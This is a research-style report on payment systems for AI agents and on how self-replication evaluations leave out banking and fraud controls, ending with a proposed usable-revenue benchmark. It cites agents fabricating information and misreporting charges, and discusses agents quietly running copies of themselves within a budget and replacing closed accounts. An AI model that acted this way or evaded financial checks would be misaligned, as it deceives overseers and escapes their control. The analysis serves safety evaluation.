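An agent that buys computing power faces further checks. Cloud providers often bill customers at the end of the month, which amounts to lending them money. To limit losses, a provider will typically test the card at signup, start new accounts on a low quota and require a separate request for large numbers of AI chips. An agent with a working card might get a small server within minutes but not the hardware it needs to run a large model.

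### One purchase by a verified agent

Visa's system is called Visa Intelligent Commerce. Cybersource, a payment company that Visa owns, uses the example of a customer who wants black running shoes in size 10.5 and will pay up to $150.

The agent's developer first has to register with Visa, which asks for the company's legal name, website, city, country and contact email, plus either a business number, such as a tax number, or the details of its relationship with an acquirer. The developer then has to go through two test environments before using real cards, and needs Visa's approval at each stage. An intermediary can enrol smaller developers, but it has to supply the same details about them. Mastercard's Matthew Driver told Business Standard that the industry is moving from "know your customer" to "know your agent", though Visa's registration still identifies the company behind the agent.

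Next the sponsor enrols a card. Visa replaces the card number with a *token* (unrelated to crypto tokens), a substitute number that works only for purchases through this agent. The issuer can approve the enrolment, decline it or ask the sponsor to prove their identity, for example with a texted code or a call from the bank. The sponsor then creates a *passkey*, a cryptographic key stored on their device, which they typically unlock with a fingerprint or PIN. If this fails, the agent cannot buy anything for that sponsor unless Visa has approved an exception.

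The sponsor can now ask for the shoes. In Cybersource's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025), the sponsor confirms the request, and the agent sends Cybersource an instruction with a spending limit, a description and an expiry time. The instruction can also name a preferred shop. The agent can later update or cancel it if the sponsor changes their mind. How well the limit protects the sponsor depends on the amount the sponsor chooses, and one sample request in the guide sets it at $10,000.

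The agent finds some shoes for $140, and the sponsor picks a pair and a card. The agent then requests payment credentials for that shop and amount. Visa compares this request with the sponsor's original instruction, so a request for $160 should fail.

The shop also needs to know whether the visitor is a registered agent. The agent signs each message to the shop with a secret key, and Visa publishes the matching public key in a directory. Cloudflare can run the check for the shop, as Lohe and Allen explain:

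1. Confirm that the message carries a signature.
2. Look up the agent's public key in the directory.
3. Check that the signature has not expired. In their example it lasts an hour.
4. Reject the message if its one-time number has appeared before, since someone may have copied an earlier request.
5. Read a label that indicates whether the agent wants to browse or pay.
6. Rebuild the text that the agent signed.
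7. Use the public key to verify the signature.

Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes a valid signature as proof that a request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The last claim is too strong, because the signature shows that the sender had a registered key, but a criminal could have taken control of the agent, or the agent could have misunderstood its sponsor. Wagner and Mushahwar add that companies running agents will hold payment credentials for many consumers, which may make them attractive targets. One break-in could then produce many purchases with valid signatures.

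After the check, the shop sends the payment through its acquirer as usual. Visa compares the shop's request with the credentials it gave the agent, and the issuer can still decline the payment. The comparison could fail if the agent and the acquirer identify the same shop in different ways, and Visa lists a mechanism for linking the two identifiers as a requirement. Visa describes the whole product as still in development and deployment.

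Finally, the agent reports the result to Cybersource, which marks the purchase as complete. The sponsor's instruction, the credentials and the outcome form a record that the parties can use if the sponsor later disputes the payment.

### How Mastercard's scheme differs

Mastercard launched its own scheme, Agent Pay, on 29 April 2025 (Mastercard, 2025). It follows much the same sequence, with registered agents, tokens and signatures that a shop can verify. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, stresses how little a shop has to change. The agent can enter a temporary code into the ordinary card fields of an existing checkout, and a company such as Cloudflare can verify the agent without any new code on the shop's website.

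Mastercard also plans to monitor agents after they register. Driver said it tracks 18 or 19 variables, including whether an agent's behaviour drifts and whether it attracts more disputes than other agents. Mastercard can review or penalise those responsible for an agent that performs badly. An agent could therefore lose access because of its payment history, as a seller can under the networks' dispute programmes.

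In March 2026, Mastercard published Verifiable Intent, an open specification for recording what a consumer authorised an AI agent to do. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, credits the specification to Mastercard and Google. The record links the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction, in a form that nobody can alter without detection.

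The specification has two modes, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. In the immediate mode, the consumer approves the exact purchase, such as three tennis balls for $5.99. In the autonomous mode, the consumer sets limits, such as a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop, and may be absent when the agent pays. An agent that buys its own computing power would need something like the autonomous mode, because in the immediate mode its sponsor would have to approve every purchase of server time.

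### Stripe, AP2 and x402

Stripe's closest equivalent to these tokens is the Shared Payment Token, which passes a buyer's payment method from one Stripe account to another. Each token specifies one seller, a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. In Kaliski's demonstration, the buyer authorised a test shop to charge up to $25. A $25 charge went through, and Stripe then declined a $50 charge.

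Agents need data and software services, often in tiny amounts, and Stripe offers the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) for buying them. In a second demonstration, a program requested weather data from a server, which replied with a price of one cent and a payment address. The program paid in the stablecoin USDC on a test network and repeated its request with proof of payment, and the server sent the data.

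The payment replaced the *API key*, a kind of password that a customer normally gets by opening an account with the seller. This matters more than the speed of the payment to an agent without a sponsor, because the agent can buy from the server without filling in a form or giving a name. MPP can also carry Shared Payment Tokens, but these require the buyer to have a conventional payment method.

The stablecoin protocol x402 works in a similar way. Both are based on an old web status code, 402, which means "payment required". Cloudflare announced on 23 September 2025 that it and the crypto exchange Coinbase would create a foundation for x402.

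According to the documentation for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), existing payment systems are built on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website, which is no longer true when an agent pays. AP2 defines signed records of what the user allowed. It does not move the money, which goes by card, bank transfer or stablecoin.

| System | Who must identify themselves | Who can cut off the agent | Can a payment be reversed? |
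|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The agent's developer and the cardholder | The cardholder, the issuer or Visa | Yes, by chargeback |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The agent's developer and the cardholder | The cardholder, the issuer or Mastercard | Yes, by chargeback |
| Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens | The two Stripe account holders, and the buyer to their card issuer or other provider | The buyer's provider or Stripe | Yes for cards; otherwise it depends on the method |
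| MPP with stablecoins | Not the payer, unless the seller asks | Each seller, for its own sales; the token issuer, by a freeze | No, but the seller can send a refund |
| AP2 | The user, as far as the payment method requires | The user or the payment provider | It depends on the method |
| x402 | Not the payer, unless the seller asks | Each seller, for its own sales; the token issuer, by a freeze | No, but the seller can send a refund |

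The table covers only what the payment systems require, and suppliers can add their own checks. Sellers of very cheap services will probably prefer payments that nobody can reverse. If a lost dispute costs a shop a $20 fee, the shop needs 2,000 one-cent sales to cover it. Sponsors benefit from reversible payments, because a chargeback may be their only way to recover money after an agent buys from a dishonest seller.

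The systems are also starting to connect. When Visa introduced its agent protocol, it said it was working with Coinbase to make the protocol compatible with x402, and its developer materials now cover MPP. A payment that starts with x402 may therefore eventually include evidence of who authorised it, if the seller wants that evidence.

### Use so far

Most records of Mastercard's Agent Pay in use describe first payments. PaymentsJournal reported that Citi and U.S. Bank cardholders would get early access, and that all US cardholders would have access by the 2025 holiday season. According to Electronic Payments International, Australia's first Agent Pay transactions took place in January 2026 with a Commonwealth Bank debit card, and New Zealand's followed in February with Westpac.

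On 2 March 2026, Santander (2026) and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. The agent paid through Santander's real payment infrastructure, in a controlled environment and within preset limits. Santander did not disclose the amount or the seller, and it stressed that the pilot was not a commercial launch. The bank planned wider testing.

Visa expanded its Agentic Ready programme worldwide in late April 2026, The Paypers reports. American Express introduced a developer kit for agent payments.

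These events show that a bank can process an agent's payment on existing card infrastructure, but they are weak evidence of how many people want agents to shop for them. Guillaume Poncin, chief technology officer of Alchemy, which sells tools to blockchain developers, predicted in the Stripe talk that agents' purchases would exceed all human transactions within a few years. Alchemy would benefit if he is right, and the first payments in three countries in early 2026 are very little evidence for such a forecast. Poncin also said that a dollar buys thousands of requests to Alchemy's service, and that most of the new protocols do not handle such small charges well.

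### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Wagner and Mushahwar give the example of a consumer who asks an AI assistant for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. The agent stayed within the budget, and the consumer had asked it to buy shoes. It is unclear whether the consumer authorised this purchase.

The networks' new records help with part of this question. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Mastercard to strengthen trust in agentic commerce* describes how the consumer, the shop, the issuer and the network could all consult the same record to see whether the agent followed its instructions. If the sponsor set a limit of $150 and the shop charged $140, nobody could seriously claim that the agent broke the limit. But the record would preserve vague instructions exactly as the sponsor wrote them, so people could still honestly disagree about whether the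 agent had found "the best deal" or "comfortable shoes".

The answer also depends on the payment method. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, limits what a consumer can lose to unauthorised transfers. It generally does not protect a consumer who gave someone else the means to pay, unless the consumer had told the bank that the person was no longer authorised. The rule refers to a "person", so how it applies to a consumer who gave software the means to pay is open to argument. Credit cards fall under different rules, and contracts largely govern a company's payments.

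The shoe purchase is even harder to judge if a criminal may be involved. The agent may have misread its instructions, someone may have hijacked it, or a criminal's agent may have impersonated it. Wagner and Mushahwar note that these cases could lead to very different outcomes but may look alike early in a dispute. They don't expect a quick resolution.

American Express has gone furthest in settling who pays for agents' mistakes. It has committed to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers. The value of this commitment will depend on what counts as an error.

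Chargebacks911 claims that the industry is deploying agent payments without the dispute procedures they need. It recommends that companies document what each agent may do and log its behaviour throughout a purchase, but it sells a system that captures such records. Wagner and Mushahwar also advise companies to keep agents' logs and to check who bears the loss under their contracts. PYMNTS, a payments news site, suggests that companies' trust in payment providers could depend on who is liable for wrong transactions.

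Whoever bears the loss when an agent makes a mistaken purchase will probably restrict agents. Sponsors who have to pay for mistakes will set low spending limits. If issuers have to pay, they may decline more of the agents' purchases, including correct ones. Sellers who expect to lose disputes over such purchases could refuse all agents, even registered ones.

### Easier with a sponsor, harder without one

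An agent with a sponsor benefits at almost every step. It no longer has to pass as a human visitor, and Mastercard expects its tokens to improve approval rates. If the sponsor has authorised a weekly budget for servers, the agent can keep paying for them with little supervision. The payment systems check who approved the budget and how much the agent spends, but not what it runs on the servers, so the agent could run copies of itself within the budget until the sponsor noticed.

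For an agent without a sponsor, the effect depends on how many other agents register. Suppose a shop receives 100 automated orders a week. Honest agents place 90 orders that earn the shop $10 each, and criminals place ten that cost it $70 each. The shop cannot tell them apart, but it accepts them all because the $900 it makes exceeds the $700 it loses.

Now suppose 80 of the honest agents register. The shop can recognise them and earns $800 from their orders. The 20 unsigned orders that remain include all ten from the criminals, and accepting all 20 would lose the shop $600. It therefore refuses them, and the ten honest agents that didn't register can no longer buy from the shop, although their behaviour hasn't changed.

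If only ten honest agents had registered, the shop would still have made $100 from the unsigned orders and kept accepting them. The new schemes may therefore have little effect on unregistered agents at first, and much more once most legitimate agents have joined. Cloudflare plans to make the change easy for shops with a ready-made rule that admits all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard while the shop's other protections keep blocking bots.

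For registration, Visa still relies on the issuer to have checked who the cardholder is. If the issuer has accepted a false or borrowed identity, the token and the passkey will link the agent's purchases to the wrong person. The agent's payments would then look more trustworthy than they are, at least until the issuer discovered the mistake and closed the account.

The stablecoin protocols leave the largest gap, because sellers that use them may not need to know who is paying. A cloud provider that bills customers monthly wants to know whom to pursue if a bill goes unpaid. If an agent pays for each hour of computing in advance with x402, and nobody can reverse the payment, the provider has no debt to collect. It then loses its main commercial reason to identify customers, though it may still want to do so for legal reasons or to prevent abuse of its servers.

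## What the replication tests leave out, and how that changes their meaning

A replication test that starts with a funded wallet leaves out few of the obstacles to spending if the cloud provider accepts stablecoins without checking who is paying. But an agent that earns its own money usually has to move it through a payment processor, bank or exchange before spending it. What a replication test shows about self-funding therefore depends on which of these companies' controls it includes.

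### Which controls the tests include

The table compares METR's 2023 pilot, the UK institute's self-replication tasks and the two AI Village fundraisers. "Present" means agents faced the real control, and "simplified" means they faced a reduced version. A control is "absent" only if the published description rules it out, for instance because the agents never received money. "Not stated" means the description is not enough to tell.

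| Control | METR's pilot | UK institute's tasks | AI Village fundraisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Absent: METR supplied the card and paid accounts | Simplified: a task on passing KYC checks | Not stated |
| Screening of automated sign-ups | Present: a CAPTCHA and a security check | Not stated | Present: "I am not a robot" boxes |
| Withheld payouts | Absent: no task brought in money | Not stated | Absent: donations went to the charities |
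| Reversals | Absent: no task brought in money | Not stated | Not stated |
| Monitoring and freezes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Conversion to bank money | Absent: the only crypto task ended with an empty wallet | Not stated | Not stated |
| Checks on spending | Simplified: METR arranged cloud permissions beforehand | Not stated | Absent: agents could not spend the donations |

The UK column is based on the institute's trends report, and some of its blanks may be filled by the institute's longer RepliBench paper. The institute's agents buy computing power, but the trends report does not specify whether the seller checks them before accepting the order.

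Kinniment and colleagues explain that staff in METR's pilot prepared some tasks by making sure the agent had a new AWS account with suitable permissions. An ordinary new customer might have had to request those permissions and wait.

People sometimes completed verification checks for the AI Village agents. AI Digest mentions that one donor to the 2026 fundraiser had earlier verified Gemini's account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by posting on X. In the merchandise contest, the agents got through the verification steps with an organiser's details. An agent that gets such help can look more independent than it is.

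Bot screening is the only control that appears in the table in its real form, and it is the one that agents are most likely to overcome as their software skills improve. None of the three columns records a case where a company withheld, reversed or froze an agent's own earnings.

### From a test score to the real world

Failure at a simplified task is usually informative. An agent that never passes a reduced identity check is unlikely to pass a bank's full one, provided that the testers got the model to perform as well as it could. Poor tools or instructions can hide a lot of ability. The UK AI Security Institute raised a cyber agent's score by almost ten percentage points after two weeks of improving its tools and instructions. Kinniment and colleagues also found that the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more of their tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI had fine-tuned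 it to be more helpful and less harmful, not to replicate.

Results about money depend just as much on the agent program used. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run a simulated online shop for a year, using two agent programs. The models finished with 53% more money on average with the program that had built-in planning and memory than with the simpler one, and Qwen3.7-Max finished with almost three times as much. Testers who had tried only the simpler program would have badly underrated that model.

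Success is weaker evidence because it covers only the parts of the task that the testers kept. An agent that passes a simulated KYC check can handle the documents and questions in the simulation, but it might still fail with a bank that compares its answers with outside records.

A test without payment controls overstates how much money an agent could keep. Most tests also leave out help that a real agent might find, and so understate that amount. An agent with a willing sponsor wouldn't need to pass a bank's identity check. The North Korean workers got round identity checks by paying Americans to receive their wages. For one task, counting the dogs in a photograph, METR expected agents either to find suitable software or to delegate the work to people, but no agent hired anyone.

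Repeated attempts help agents too. METR gave each agent one attempt at each task, while the UK institute reports an average over ten attempts. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. The 97% figure is a fair estimate for an agent that can try ten unconnected cloud providers, but not for one that keeps applying to the same bank.

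Nobody has measured how large these opposite errors are, so a score of 60% could overstate or understate what an agent can do in the real world.

Agents may also behave differently because they think they are in a test. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that agents increasingly made this assumption late in 2025, although their websites, emails and audience were real. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning, "It's Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation." An agent that thinks its customers are simulated may ignore their refund requests, or it may treat them unusually well because it expects to be graded. A score for simulated trading could therefore be too high or too low.

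### One pass at account opening and a year of trading

A test of account opening produces a single result, but a bank or processor can close the account in any later month. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of opening an account and then faces the same risk of closure every month. Its chance of still having the account is:

**chance of an open account = chance of passing the first check × (1 − monthly closure risk)^months**

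The closure risks in the table are invented, because there seem to be no published figures for accounts that agents use.

| Monthly closure risk | Open after 3 months | Open after 6 months | Open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 80% | 71% |
| 10% | 66% | 48% | 25% |
| 30% | 31% | 11% | 1% |

All three agents would score 90% on the account-opening test. After a year, one would probably still be trading and another would almost certainly have lost its account. Passing the account-opening test every time would raise the middle-row agent's chance of lasting a year only from 25% to 28%. Halving its monthly closure risk to 5% would raise that chance from 25% to 49%.

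Treating the risk as constant is a simplification, because new accounts probably face more scrutiny than old ones and the risk might jump after a sudden rise in sales. The table also leaves out the balance, which the bank may hold for months after closing the account.

An agent could try to replace the accounts it loses. Qu and colleagues argue that replicating agents persist if they start copies faster than others take them down, and the same condition applies to accounts. If a group of agents has 20 accounts, each with a 10% chance of being closed in a given month, it loses about two a month. To replace them, it needs to submit about two applications a month if 90% succeed, but 20 if only 10% do.

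The group's survival also depends on whether its accounts close separately or together. If each of its 20 accounts has a 10% chance of closing each month, independently of the others, and the group opens no new ones, the chance that all 20 have closed within a year is about 0.1%. If a bank instead recognises the agents as copies, and each month has a 10% chance of closing every account at once, that chance is 72%. A test that runs one agent at a time cannot detect the difference, because the monthly risk to any one account is the same in both cases.

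### Why testers leave friction out

Testers have good reasons to avoid real banks. A researcher who lets an agent open an account under a false name may be breaking the law, and one who lets it deceive customers harms people who never agreed to take part. Close supervision can prevent this. In METR's pilot, a person approved every action an agent took in a web browser, which is practical for an afternoon's task but not for six months of trading.

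Real-world tests are also hard to repeat. A bank can change its rules between two runs without telling anyone. Writing about the AI Village fundraisers, Tekofsky similarly argues that the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened, so nobody can recreate its conditions.

Safety testers may prefer a result that errs on the side of caution. Payment controls differ between countries and could weaken, so it is useful to know what an agent could do if they failed. If the agent cannot replicate even when given accounts and money, the testers don't have to rely on any bank to stop it.

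This argument works only if the test gives an upper bound. To get one, testers must remove obstacles and also give the agent the best available tools and as much help as it could find in the real world. METR did not claim to have provided such tools and help.

As scores rise, there is more reason for tests to include obstacles such as fraud checks and account freezes. If an agent passes every task after being given accounts and money, the test hasn't shown any limit on what it can do, or whether it could have obtained the accounts and money itself. A developer deciding how strictly to guard a model's weights would want to know that, as would a regulator choosing between tighter rules for banks and for cloud providers.

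Agents also need separate skills to handle delays and holds. In the shortest run described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed its stock had arrived before it had. It failed to fill the machine, tried to contact a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When charges continued, it reported them as unauthorised. This was an early model, but the episode shows how an agent can mistake an ordinary delay for a breakdown and make things worse. An agent would have even less information if a bank held a payment without explaining why.

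Testers could run the same agent with and without financial controls, such as fraud checks and account freezes, and publish both results. The run without controls would help them judge how dangerous the agent is if the controls fail, and comparing the two runs would help them judge how much the controls achieve. Precautions against a stolen model should still be based on the result without controls, because whoever stole it could also pay its bills.

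### What existing simulations cover

Researchers have built many of the parts needed to test self-funding, but for other purposes. *AutoVend* (2026) surveys tests in which an agent runs a simulated business, such as an online shop, a supermarket or vending machines. These tests mostly score the agent by the money it ends with, which makes them better models of self-funding than a test of whether it can complete a single sale.

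*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published model of delayed payment. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online shops for a simulated year. When it ships an order, the customer's payment, less the platform's commission, goes into escrow. After nine days the money moves to a platform wallet, and the agent must withdraw it to a bank account before using it to pay bills. The platform takes refunds out of the escrow.

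In one example, the agent pays ¥2,447 for 40 units of stock and receives the first cash from selling them on day 16. A business that ends ten days in a row with a negative bank balance goes bankrupt, even if it has sold at a profit but left the proceeds in its wallet. Four of the 18 models went bankrupt in some runs. The most successful, GPT-5.6 Sol, turned its ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million on average, yet it ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers.

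*MerchantBench* includes something closer to account closure. The agent begins with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan. The platform fines it for problems such as late deliveries and takes unpaid fines from the deposit, and the shop closes when the deposit runs out. The simulation stops creating orders after 365 days and counts the money once the open orders settle. The best combination of model and agent program made 27% as much as the average of three people who had never run an online shop. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than a simple program with fixed rules.

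Shi and colleagues let the agent see the conditions under which its shop would close. A real bank doesn't have to give such a warning. Shi and colleagues describe an order from purchase to settlement, and Fan and colleagues describe how the money moves, but neither description includes an identity check or a freeze.

*FraudBench* (2026) simulates a bank with customer accounts, disputes and applications under synthetic identities, but its AI agent works for the bank. The same paper lists older simulators that generate artificial mobile payments and money-laundering networks. A tester could take the agent from a shop simulation, make it a customer of a simulated bank like the one in *FraudBench*, and use artificial transactions from other customers to measure how often the bank flags honest sellers.

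Tests of agents' spending fill another gap. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues complained that no comprehensive benchmark measured an agent's revenue and running costs together. *Agent Money Benchmark* has since counted the cost of the data agents buy and of running the models, but its agents earn nothing. It estimates that $21 to $71 of every $100 is wasted, depending on the model.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports running costs alongside the results of a simulated start-up. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, but GLM-5 cost one eleventh as much to run. An agent that paid for its own computing might do better with the cheaper model.

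A search of papers published up to November 2026 found no test in which an agent earns money, pays its own running costs and faces identity checks, delayed disputes, reserves, reviews and freezes.

### A test of usable revenue

A suitable test could give an agent a simulated shop, a small starting balance and six months to trade. The agent would sell written reports to simulated customers through a card processor, a bank and a crypto exchange, each with its own rules. The simulation would deduct the real cost of running the model and the agent's bills for tools and servers from its balance, and would stop the agent if it could not pay.

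The testers would run the agent under many combinations of settings, because nobody knows the correct values for an agent's account. Lawful trials with real shops could later narrow the range of plausible values for some settings.

| Feature | Settings to compare | What a lawful trial could check |
|---|---|---|
| Payouts | After two days, or after a month | Actual payout dates |
| Reserve | None, or 10% for six months | The terms that processors offer |
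| Disputes | Few or many, arriving up to 120 days after a sale | How many arrive, when and why |
| Account reviews | Rare or frequent, including reviews of honest sellers | How often the bank asks questions |
| Freezes | A week, three months or permanent | Little, if freezes are rare |
| Closure | A monthly risk of 0% to 30%, separate or shared between copies | A rough rate after many months |
| Help | None, a sponsor, or paid assistants | The hours that people spend helping |

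Disputes should depend partly on what the agent does. A simulated customer who receives a poor report should be more likely to complain, and one who gets a quick refund should be less likely to start a dispute. An agent that earns more this month by ignoring complaints would then face more disputes later.

The simulated bank would sometimes hold a payment and ask for an invoice or an explanation. Its decisions should follow fixed rules, and a language model should only write its letters. Fan and colleagues designed their suppliers this way because an eloquent agent might persuade a supplier played by a language model to accept an absurdly low price. A bank played by a model would have the same weakness, and the test might end up measuring the agent's skill at manipulating another model.

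In a payment test, the agent should not be able to guess the right strategy from clues on the first day. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes SMB Bench, in which a model buys produce for a wholesaler over 90 days. In some tasks, repeated shortages gradually drive away restaurant customers. The researchers screened 42 candidate tasks and kept 18, so that scores would depend on adapting to delayed effects. They also compared the models with three controllers that do not use a language model. Similar controllers in a payment test would show whether an agent's success required skill or the settings were too easy.

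It would also help if different people wrote the bank's rules and built the agents. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, discusses the risk of having one author write both the attack and the detector. Former bank compliance staff could write rules that the agents' developers had never seen.

The main result should be each month's usable revenue, taken from the simulated accounts and not from the agent's own report, because agents sometimes fabricate information. AI Digest reviewed 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to do this and then did it. After six months of trading, the simulation should continue without new sales until the last dispute deadline has passed and the processor has released its reserves. The testers could then subtract any late losses and publish the share of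 agents that had covered their costs throughout.

Each run should be paired with one that has the same customers but no payment or fraud controls. If an agent finishes with $50,000 without the controls and $20,000 with them, they cost it $30,000. Removing one control at a time would show which ones mattered. For example, reserves held by a payment processor might ruin an agent with little cash and barely affect one with savings, while a permanent freeze would hurt the agent with savings more.

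In the lawful trials, an agent with a sponsor would run a real shop, and the testers would compare its payouts and disputes with the simulation's predictions. The trials would have to run for months because account closures may be rare. If ten shops each faced a 2% monthly risk of account closure, the testers should expect about one closure in six months, and at 10% they should expect about five. A trial of that size could distinguish a low risk from a high one but could not measure the risk precisely.

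Sponsored trials could not confirm the settings for an agent without a sponsor, so results for such an agent would remain conditional. For example, if its accounts faced a 20% monthly risk of closure, about one in four would last six months. Such a result would still be more useful than a single pass on an account-opening test, because banks and investigators could compare the assumed risk with the closures they see.

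Someone could also misuse the same simulator to train agents to avoid account reviews. Testers could publish the scores and the range of settings but keep the bank's detection rules private.
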